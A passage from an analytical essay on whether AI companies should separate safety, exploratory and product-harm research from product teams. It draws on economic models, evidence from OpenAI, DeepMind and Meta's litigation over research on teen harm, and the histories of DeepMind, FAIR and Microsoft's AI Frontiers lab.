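The argument assumes that the person who decides on a launch is neutral, which may not hold in an AI company. Product managers and sales staff already argue for launching, so a separate safety team can supply the opposing case. But the executive who hears both cases may also gain from launching.

### When research belongs outside a firm

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats a university as a commitment to let scientists choose their own projects and methods, whereas a firm's owner can always direct them. The firm gets more focused work but has to pay scientists more, because they value this freedom and accept lower pay to keep it.

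In their model a line of research has several stages, and only success at every stage yields a product. At each stage scientists can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does not advance the line. They prefer the practical strategy with probability α. In a university they do as they like and earn R. A firm makes them follow the practical strategy, which costs them z when they dislike it, so it must pay R + (1 − α)z. If completing the stage is worth Π, the expected gain from employing one scientist is

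- in a firm: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university: αpΠ − R

The firm does better when pΠ is greater than z. Early on, Π is small because many later stages could still fail, so control is not worth the extra wages. Π grows with every success, so research should move from the university to the firm at some point and should not move back.

Aghion and colleagues give an example with eight stages. Under the best arrangement, a university handles the first three and a firm the last five, and the project has a 7.8% chance of yielding a product. If the university instead sells the idea after the first stage, as soon as any firm will pay for it, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the firm hires only about two scientists for the next stage. The example favours universities because it assumes their scientists work for free. A second version of the model adds another disadvantage of moving a project to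 a firm early. Scientists who depart from the practical strategy sometimes open up new lines of research, and a firm will direct them away from such work if its payoff is too distant.

A company can try to offer researchers freedom internally. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which apparently let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But the manager keeps the formal right to intervene, and as a project gets closer to a payoff, has more reason to study it closely and then take control. Administrators of a non-profit have less reason to intervene because their pay does not depend on profits. This difference is the clearest theoretical case for moving exploratory research into another organisation.

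The wage advantage may matter less in AI than in biology. Aghion and colleagues rely on a study of biologists' job offers that put the pay gap at roughly 20–30%, which they think understates the value of freedom. But giving scientists freedom doesn't reduce the price of chips, one of the largest costs at a company such as Anthropic. The model therefore fits theoretical work on a small budget better than the training of large models.

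### What separation can cost

The first theoretical argument against separation is that engineers and testers need each other's knowledge. Engineers know which part of a model they changed last week, and testers know which tests a model can pass without being safe, so a barrier between them makes both groups worse at their jobs. Rewarding them for opposing each other adds to the problem, because a product team that expects testers to use its admissions against it will admit less. Advocacy may therefore lead both groups to search for more information but share less of it.

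Resources pose a similar problem. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examines 35 attempts by 15 business units in nine industries to launch breakthrough products or services. In 15 attempts, the company used an "ambidextrous" structure, giving the new unit its own processes and culture but tying it closely to senior management. More than 90% of these reached their goals. About a quarter of the seven attempts run by ordinary departments succeeded. All nine cross-functional teams failed, as did all four teams that worked outside the company's structure without its support.

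The groups are small, and because companies chose their own structures, good leadership might explain both the choice and the success. Changes within the same project are more persuasive evidence. Seven of the eight projects that switched to the ambidextrous structure improved substantially, although a company that reorganises a struggling project often changes its leader and funding too.

*USA Today*'s online service, launched in 1995, had its own staff, culture and floor of the building. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, and the online service ran short of cash and lost talented people. Its head wanted to spin it off. The publisher instead appointed a new head, kept the units separate and brought their leaders together in daily editorial meetings. He also replaced the executives' separate targets with a common bonus based on growth across the newspaper,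 website and television. The online service became an important source of profit, but nobody can say how it would have done as an independent company.

This solution depends heavily on senior executives. In *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (2008), O'Reilly and Tushman describe the ability to run new and mature businesses together as a skill of the senior team. They also accept March's point that customer demand and profits usually tilt decisions towards exploitation. The executives who are supposed to protect the separate unit from this pressure are therefore subject to it themselves.

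A separated unit may also lose influence even if it keeps its budget. Aghion and colleagues distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which passes to experts when the boss knows too little to overrule them. If isolation leaves safety researchers knowing less about a model than the product team does, the product team gains real authority regardless of who has formal authority. The researchers' advice then becomes less useful, executives consult them less, and the researchers learn even less about the next model. A right to attend launch meetings would help only if the researchers also had up-to-date access to the model.

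### Different predictions for different research

The table sets out what each theory implies for the three kinds of research.

| Theory | Exploratory research | Safety research and testing | Product-harm research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask pay | Flat pay and no product targets | Flat pay and no bonus for speed or number of tests | Flat pay and no reward for growth in users |
| Exploration and exploitation | A protected budget and time to develop unusual ideas | Testers who keep their own views, with a quick route for findings | Protected time for harms that emerge slowly |
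| Advocates | No clear prediction, as there is rarely a two-sided decision | A team that gains by finding flaws, and an impartial person to decide | Researchers who challenge the product team's claims using the same data |
| University or firm | Outside firms while the payoff is distant | Outside firms for early theory, inside or close by for tests before a launch | Outside firms if freedom to choose questions matters more than access |
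| Ambidexterity | A separate unit with joint leadership and a shared bonus | Close links at the top, but a shared bonus would create a conflict of interest | Close links to obtain data, with the same danger from a shared bonus |

The needs of exploratory and safety research clash most directly over the shared bonus. At *USA Today*, the bonus gave newspaper executives a reason to help a unit they had regarded as a rival. In a safety team, it would reduce testers' pay when they delayed a launch. A company could still bring the leaders together through meetings and shared budgets, but it would have to exclude testers from the shared bonus.

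The theories also disagree about how to pay testers. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, testers search harder if they gain when their evidence changes a decision. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that a bonus for each flaw would lead testers to report many trivial ones, because Alder can count flaws more easily than it can judge their importance. The greater danger could be too little searching or too many trivial reports, depending on whether someone outside the team can verify a finding. Anyone can repeat Noor's demonstration that a model forwards passwords, so rewarding it carries little risk. It is much harder to check a warning that a model might behave differently once it detects that nobody is testing it, so a flat salary is safer for that kind of finding.

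These models help product-harm research least, because researchers with more freedom to publish tend to have less access to usage logs. For these researchers, a contract or law that guarantees access may matter as much as who employs them.

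## Does commercial pressure change what AI researchers do?

The first premise of the argument for separation is that commercial goals distort research. Nobody can test this by comparing the same researchers at a working company with and without commercial pressure, so the evidence consists of counts of published papers, accounts from current and former staff, and internal documents from lawsuits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta also builds AI models, but these documents are mostly about social media, so they are evidence about AI companies only by analogy.

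### What companies choose to study

Strauss and colleagues compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI and searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "testing". An OpenAI model then removed papers that used these words but weren't about safety or reliability, which left 1,178. It sorted each remaining paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment (making models behave as people intend), privacy and security, or ethics and bias. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

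Safety research as a whole made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

A separate keyword search of all the generative AI papers found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters. Dividing the counts by each group's total output shows where the two groups differ.

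| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
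| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote far less than universities about medicine, misinformation and finance, but roughly twice as much about accuracy, which covers coding errors and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Commercial pressure could explain this pattern, because paying customers notice those errors, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. But Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, whose staff would write about medicine anyway. The numbers are also so small that a few differently worded abstracts could change them.

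On addiction to chatbots and relationships with them, the search found no papers from either group, so that gap is not peculiar to companies.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology, a concern with unlikely but catastrophic dangers from the model itself. A researcher with that concern would study unreleased models even at a company with nothing to sell, so a count of topics can't distinguish the two motives. It also can't distinguish studies a company never ran from studies it ran but didn't publish. Because each safety paper got only one label, some work on the behaviour of released products was counted as alignment, including papers on chatbots' tendency to flatter users, some of them by Anthropic, which sells a chatbot.

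### Who gets the computing power

Staff accounts can show more about motives. In February 2026 The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report in which ten current and former OpenAI employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People close to the company said it often refused requests for computing power from researchers who weren't working on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators felt neglected, and one person said the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's.

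Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's computing power and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers themselves had proposed.

Both accounts could be true, because a majority share can still be shrinking. They could also both be true if "foundational" research includes work on better language models, since OpenAI could then devote most of its chips to foundational research while turning down nearly everyone who wanted to try something else. Figures for each type of project over several years would settle the question, but Chen gave none. Anthropic's figure for its safety work is more precise, but it covers a single week, so it can't show a trend.

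The departure of Jerry Tworek, the vice-president who wanted to work on continual learning, can also be read in two ways. He left in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI, whose leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. People familiar with the dispute said Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and considered language models more promising. That is an ordinary disagreement over priorities, and OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining later in 2026 suggests Pachocki's view was reasonable. But OpenAI also sold language models, so a purely commercial decision would have looked the same from outside.

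Google also reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, within about a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

### What companies hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish research at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists there (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the "transformer" papers today, which described the design that most language models use. DeepMind replied that the changes help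 researchers find out early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the blogger Berkowitz's summary.

A six-month embargo protects a trade secret without making the paper less accurate. Selective publication does more damage because it changes what outsiders believe about a model. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind also held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Wanting to make Google look good would not explain withholding the work on OpenAI.

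Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits the scientists' account. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, where DeepMind's rules didn't apply, so publication counts don't show whether those rules caused DeepMind's decline.

Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham, in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company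 of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave "more freedom to publish" as one of his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, but still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

OpenAI says that its economic research has expanded and remains rigorous. After Cunningham left, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle News. Particle News also says that the economists report to the chief global affairs officer, so the executive who handles OpenAI's relations with governments manages the people who measure whether its products eliminate jobs. This is a conflict of interest even if it has never altered a paper. OpenAI says it also brings in university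 economists part-time to lead their own research. These economists have academic reputations to protect. Since most of the critics are anonymous and the disputed drafts are private, outsiders can't compare what the economists wrote with what OpenAI released.

### Meta's research on harm to its users

Such comparisons are becoming possible at Meta. In 2020 its scientists and the survey firm Nielsen ran a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). American school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and dismissed the results as tainted by bad press. Their filing states that staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy,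 that the findings were valid, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). One employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that Mercury was a pilot to find out whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that it failed to overcome them, according to Legal Reader. People who have heard that Facebook makes users miserable may feel better after quitting because they expect to. This is a serious scientific objection, but it would justify a better study, and the school districts complain that Meta didn't pursue one.

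Meta's lawyers became closely involved in research after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal findings about Instagram's effects on teenagers. Two former researchers described the change under oath in September 2025, in a hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, said that lawyers or managers monitored every stage of a project, limited the questions researchers could ask and sometimes edited reports. He testified that when a study of virtual reality headsets in Germany found that underage users had received demands for sex acts and nude photos, Meta told the team to erase the evidence. Cayce Savage was at first the only researcher studying whether Meta's virtual reality software was safe for children. She told the senators she couldn't say what percentage of children came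 to harm because Meta had not allowed her to find out.

Sattizahn also gave a rare example of pay influencing what a company does with research. His work on Facebook Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods, found harms ranging from fraud to physical assault. He proposed simple protections, such as making it harder to message a stranger with a single click. Product teams refused them, he said, because their success and bonuses depended on user engagement. This closely resembles the bonus problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

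A Meta spokesperson called the testimony "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. According to Fox News, the company said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety and well-being. Meta had fired Sattizahn, so he may bear a grudge. But both witnesses described lawyers shaping individual studies, which could happen without a blanket ban, and the number of approved studies doesn't show what lawyers removed from them before approval.

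Court records support part of the testimony. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four internal Meta documents from late 2022 to mid-2023 and described them in her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk. The fourth concerned a presentation researchers had planned to give Meta executives about harmful content. Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate.

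Conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but they lose that protection if the client uses the advice for a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found "probable cause" to apply this exception but expressly left open whether Meta had done anything wrong. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, two California courts looked at the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. One found no sign that Meta had destroyed the research, since the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both survive. In June a federal magistrate rejected a similar attempt by the states but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media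 MDL* (2026). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand, finding no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

The courts disagree about confidentiality and concealment of evidence, but a company can steer its research without concealing evidence from a court. The other California court held that lawyers may advise on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the client doesn't destroy evidence or hide it in litigation. Supporters of separation want to remove exactly this kind of influence, which the court treats as ordinary legal advice.

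A senior data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that Meta should keep its user research private because outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent it, as he had seen after a famous leak, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Publicity also gives companies a reason not to study harm. The states that sued Meta over harm to teenagers relied heavily on the company's own research, according to the privacy group EPIC. They would have had less evidence if Meta had never studied the harm.

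That case ended in August 2026 with a $17 billion settlement covering 47 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* reported that Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to an independent auditor with wide access to its information. The deal, which still needed a court's approval, also provides for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. The states evidently did not want to rely on Meta's own researchers for the audit or the research on teenagers' well-being.

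### What happens in drug research

Medicine has more evidence on whether the source of money affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research comparing drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. It drew on 75 papers and appeared in the Cochrane database, a leading collection of systematic reviews in medicine.

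Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (relative risk 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), according to Medical Xpress (2017). If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, with a relative risk of 1.34, or about 67 out of 100 on the same assumption. Their conclusions agreed with their results less often, with a relative risk of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though this figure comes from only six papers.

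These numbers measure how often a study favours the product, not how much it exaggerates the benefit. Nineteen papers reported on the size of the benefit, but the reviewers couldn't combine them because the data were too inconsistent, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Sponsored studies didn't seem to report harms any differently from other studies, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the result to AI safety testing, where the main fear is that companies will play down dangers.

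*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), a journal version of the review, found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies were better at "blinding", which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard checks for bias can't explain the pattern.

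One innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. A less innocent one is that the bias enters before the trial starts, through the choice of question, dose or rival treatment. Philosophers of science call this design bias. O'Connor (2026) argues in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* that Meta documents made public in October 2026 contain explicit plans for it. The same release shows Meta rejecting internal proposals to study how social media affects teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

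If bias enters through the choice of tests, an auditor who checks whether an AI company ran its tests correctly will miss it. The company can report every result honestly and still have chosen tests its model was likely to pass. To fix this, someone else would need a say in which tests the company runs.

### What researchers learn from customers

The main argument against the premise is that researchers learn from commercial use which problems matter. Chen made this argument in his reply to the Financial Times, saying that real-world use strengthens OpenAI's science by speeding up feedback and adding rigour. ChatGPT began in 2022 as a research preview, and people's use of it changed the field.

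The paper counts give this argument some support. Companies probably pay more attention to accuracy because of what they hear from customers, and false answers are a problem for everyone. Other researchers also make more use of company work. Strauss and colleagues found that the average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations, against 22 for a university paper, although fame and better access to chips could explain much of the gap. Even Sattizahn's case partly fits the argument, because he could document fraud and assault on Marketplace only by working at the company that ran it.

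But researchers who notice a problem may not be free to pursue it. A company has reason to fix faults that drive customers away, such as invented facts. If a chatbot keeps lonely people talking for hours, though, the usage figures that would worry a researcher look like success to the product team. Commercial pressure should therefore help fix faults that cost the company money and hinder research on faults that earn it money. The evidence from Meta, including its bonuses for engagement, fits this prediction well.

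Meta may be a worse case than most, because an AI company that sells advertising has more to gain from long conversations than one that sells subscriptions. But there are already signs of the same strain at OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who led its research on how models should behave, left for Anthropic around the start of 2026. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

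The evidence that commercial pressure changes what researchers do is strongest for product-harm research, where sworn testimony and internal documents both support it. It is weaker for exploratory research, because OpenAI's leaders may have reallocated computing chips for sound scientific reasons. For safety research, the paper counts show that companies and universities differ in emphasis, but not that commercial pressure caused the difference. DeepMind's reported suppression of unflattering results would be stronger evidence if the suppressed papers were available.

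## Research divisions inside product companies: DeepMind, FAIR and Microsoft Research

The second premise of the argument for separation is that a barrier inside one company can hold back commercial pressure. Google, Meta and Microsoft have all tried such a barrier for exploratory research. Each gave a group of scientists their own managers and considerable freedom from product deadlines, and each later put those scientists under executives who were also responsible for shipping models. The separation lasted about nine years at Google and Meta, and three at Microsoft's newest lab.

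### DeepMind's attempts to leave Google

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. Google bought the company in 2014 for around $650 million, according to The Indian Express. DeepMind had little revenue, and the sale let its founders continue their research without looking for customers. Hassabis later recalled that they could stay in London, run DeepMind themselves and stay out of product work. In those years, DeepMind's researchers built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, for which Hassabis and a colleague received a share of a Nobel Prize.

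The founders wanted firmer protection than Google's goodwill. When Google created its holding company, Alphabet, in 2015, Hassabis asked to make DeepMind a standalone unit within it, as Google's self-driving car project, Waymo, soon became. People familiar with the effort say that Alphabet executives, including then finance chief Ruth Porat, refused because they thought AI was too important strategically and because DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

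Later proposals went further. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders sought a legal structure used by non-profit groups because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They also proposed a partial spin-out. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, explained that such structures made no financial sense for Google, which had paid more than $500 million for the lab and was still covering its losses. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

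British filings support Google's point about money. In the five years to 2024, all of DeepMind's revenue, more than $7.8 billion, came from other parts of Google, and the lab used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses. An independent DeepMind would still have needed Google as a customer or funder, so a split would not have ended its financial dependence. Alphabet did allow a separate company for drug discovery, Isomorphic Labs, which has something to sell to companies other than Google. It has raised $600 million and signed partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

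DeepMind was always a legally separate company, but it had no independent board, much like Telia's network subsidiary in Sweden. DeepMind stated in its 2021 accounts that its directors had intended to promote the company's long-term success, as Britain's Companies Act requires. But the Act ties that success to the benefit of shareholders, and Google's parent owned all of DeepMind. The directors' duty therefore gave them little ground to resist Google if it wanted more help with products.

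### From the merger with Brain to August 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a separate American AI lab started in 2011. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that they needed to work faster and simplify decision-making. A vice-president of product joined his leadership team, and a new Scientific Board under Koray Kavukcuoglu began to oversee research direction.

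The merger made Hassabis the most powerful AI executive at Google, and it also made him responsible for the models in Google's products. Before it, he could tell Google that products were someone else's job. Afterwards, protecting a long-term project meant taking resources from a launch he was also responsible for.

The merged lab did well commercially at first. Gemini 3, released in November 2025, prompted OpenAI's own code red, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google then fell behind in coding, and its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release deadlines in mid-2026.

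On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, a job with few direct reports. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left the same day with three colleagues to found a research company, Discovery Loop. Google says the two moves were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

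Hassabis said that AGI was close and that he wanted to concentrate on it. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab had lost some of its independence, though one called the change a small step in a gradual trend. Pichai had taken an earlier step in June 2025, when he made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to him. The role put Kavukcuoglu in charge of AI-powered product development, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Senior leaders at Google Cloud, which sells AI to businesses, welcomed Kavukcuoglu's new job as good for commercialisation, according to a source quoted in a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried.

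A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The promise included no commitment on DeepMind's budget or share of computing power, so outsiders have nothing to check it against.

The missed deadlines should not be blamed on DeepMind's independence. One engineer said Google neglected coding in mid-2025 because it was preoccupied with two commercial priorities, protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. The release of Gemini 4 is equally weak evidence for the new structure, since Google had begun to train it before Hassabis stepped back.

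Departures are also hard to interpret. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers went there too. Some staff told Nolan they were frustrated at being behind. They also described colleagues hurrying to join companies about to list their shares, which would attract researchers however much freedom they had.

### FAIR and the groups that overtook it

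Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, in December 2013 to set up Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. LeCun kept his professorship at New York University. FAIR's researchers published widely and gave away software, including PyTorch, which AI developers across the industry use to build models. Facebook's advertising profits paid for this, and the lab's academic character helped the company hire scientists who might otherwise have stayed at universities. Facebook offered them both freedom and high pay, so they did not face the trade-off between the two that Aghion and colleagues describe.

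LeCun stopped running FAIR in 2018 and became Facebook's chief AI scientist, keeping his prestige and a public platform. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, moved FAIR into Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets.

FAIR's own success brought the decisive change. In February 2023 its researchers released Llama, a language model that outside developers quickly adopted. Within days Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI, which took over later versions. Handing a project to the commercial side as it nears commercial use is sensible and can free a research lab for longer-term work, but FAIR then had to compete for chips with a group whose results Zuckerberg could see in Meta's apps.

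Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Zuckerberg responded by hiring Alexandr Wang, who had led the data company Scale AI, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang made FAIR one of its four groups that August and told staff that Meta would try to use FAIR's ideas in the large models built by another group, TBD Lab. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across the organisation, including some at FAIR but none at TBD Lab. Wang argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

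LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave to start a company. He wanted to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves, and had long argued that language models could not lead to human-level intelligence. Meta's leaders were betting on language models. Like Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI, LeCun's involved a scientific disagreement in which one side also had a product to improve. FAIR continued after he left, but Wang had given it the job of supplying ideas to a group that builds Meta's main models. A lab in that position will find it hard to defend work that the group can't use.

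Meta's models recovered. Nolan reported that by August 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Meta's best model above the strongest one Google had shipped. Meta had also spent enormous sums on new researchers and chips in the meantime, so FAIR's demotion may have contributed little to the recovery.

### Microsoft's AI Frontiers

Microsoft founded its research division, Microsoft Research, in 1991. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher John Langford and several colleagues set up a lab there called AI Frontiers. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), Langford recalls that ChatGPT had convinced them that lone researchers could no longer compete. They thought that even someone with a clever idea would finish late and could not assemble strong enough comparisons to show that the idea was worth pursuing.

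The lab grew to about 50 people. Much of its work was on AI agents, including AutoGen, a framework for coordinating them, and Fara, an agent that operates a computer. Langford's colleagues in New York worked on more basic changes to how models learn. Langford thought the lab was doing pioneering work for its size, though it was often short of computing power.

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the lab into Microsoft AI, a much larger division that builds the company's own models and whose leaders came from the startup Inflection. Langford describes their philosophy as scaling, meaning bigger models and more data, and "aggressively not research". He could not get the division to use his group's innovations, or even seriously consider them, so he found places for his staff as best he could and left. He believes every other founding leader of the lab reached a similar conclusion.

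Microsoft Research describes the move quite differently on its *AI Frontiers* page, calling Microsoft AI a "natural fit" and promising that the lab will pursue the same goals there. Microsoft has not publicly answered Langford's criticism, according to Mint. As EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) pointed out, the page lists Ece Kamar as the lab's director, and it isn't clear whether Langford means that the whole lab is over or only the group he helped found. The page dates from 14 September, about two months before his post, so it can't show how much of the lab remains.

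In one of the disputed projects, Langford and his co-authors designed a "full-bandwidth transformer", a variant of the standard design for language models. They trained versions with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on up to 400 billion tokens (fragments of text). These did as well as, or nearly as well as, standard models trained on about 50% more text, according to EconoTimes. Langford adds that experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest a variant of the new design might match a standard model twice its size.

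If that held for the largest models, it would save Microsoft a lot of money. But the published tests used very small models, and many ideas that help small models stop helping as models grow. An executive with a fixed number of chips can reasonably prefer to use them for scaling, whose returns Langford himself calls far more predictable. But nobody can find out whether the idea works at full size without using those chips. Microsoft AI's leaders could therefore end up supporting very little research without being hostile to it, which is the drift that March described.

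### The companies' case for integration

When companies fold their labs into product divisions, the first problem they cite is duplicated effort. Google funded two labs that both aimed to build general AI, and for years they worked separately. Langford, though a critic of integration, counted at least four teams within Microsoft Research that were each trying to build software for creating models. Three of them kept their code out of the division's shared collection. Dividing chips among rival teams may also leave a company with several weak models.

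Executives also blame separate labs for slow launches. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI used the design to launch a popular chatbot first, and some Alphabet leaders later regretted the missed opportunity. This is weaker evidence against separate labs than it seems, because the researchers worked at Google itself rather than at DeepMind. Google was also reluctant to release a chatbot, and bringing researchers closer to product managers would not have changed that.

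After Hassabis stepped back, the commentator M.G. Siegler argued for a single chief. The Week's *Google* quotes him blaming Google's half-finished chat and coding products on "too many cooks" and expecting Kavukcuoglu to do better alone.

After seeing OpenAI's progress, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly asked the head of Microsoft Research why the division existed when OpenAI had done more with 250 people. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Microsoft Research covers most of computer science, while OpenAI had bet nearly everything on a few large models and had Microsoft's money and computers behind it. It still strongly supports concentrating researchers on fewer projects, and Langford drew much the same lesson when he set up AI Frontiers. But OpenAI's researchers worked outside Microsoft's product divisions, so their success also shows what a focused lab can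 do at some distance from the company that pays for it.

Researchers can also suffer from too much distance, since a lab completely protected from the product side may lose the chance to change a product. Langford decided against returning to Microsoft Research partly because he didn't want to work where his research had "no path to real use".

### What protected the labs, and whether anything bound the companies

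A respected founder gave a lab limited protection. Hassabis had enough standing to keep DeepMind out of the product business for nine years, but then led the merged unit that ended that separation. LeCun stayed at Meta through every reorganisation of FAIR until late 2025 but did not stop any of them. He had given up managing the lab long before. AI Frontiers had no founder as famous as either man and lasted only three years.

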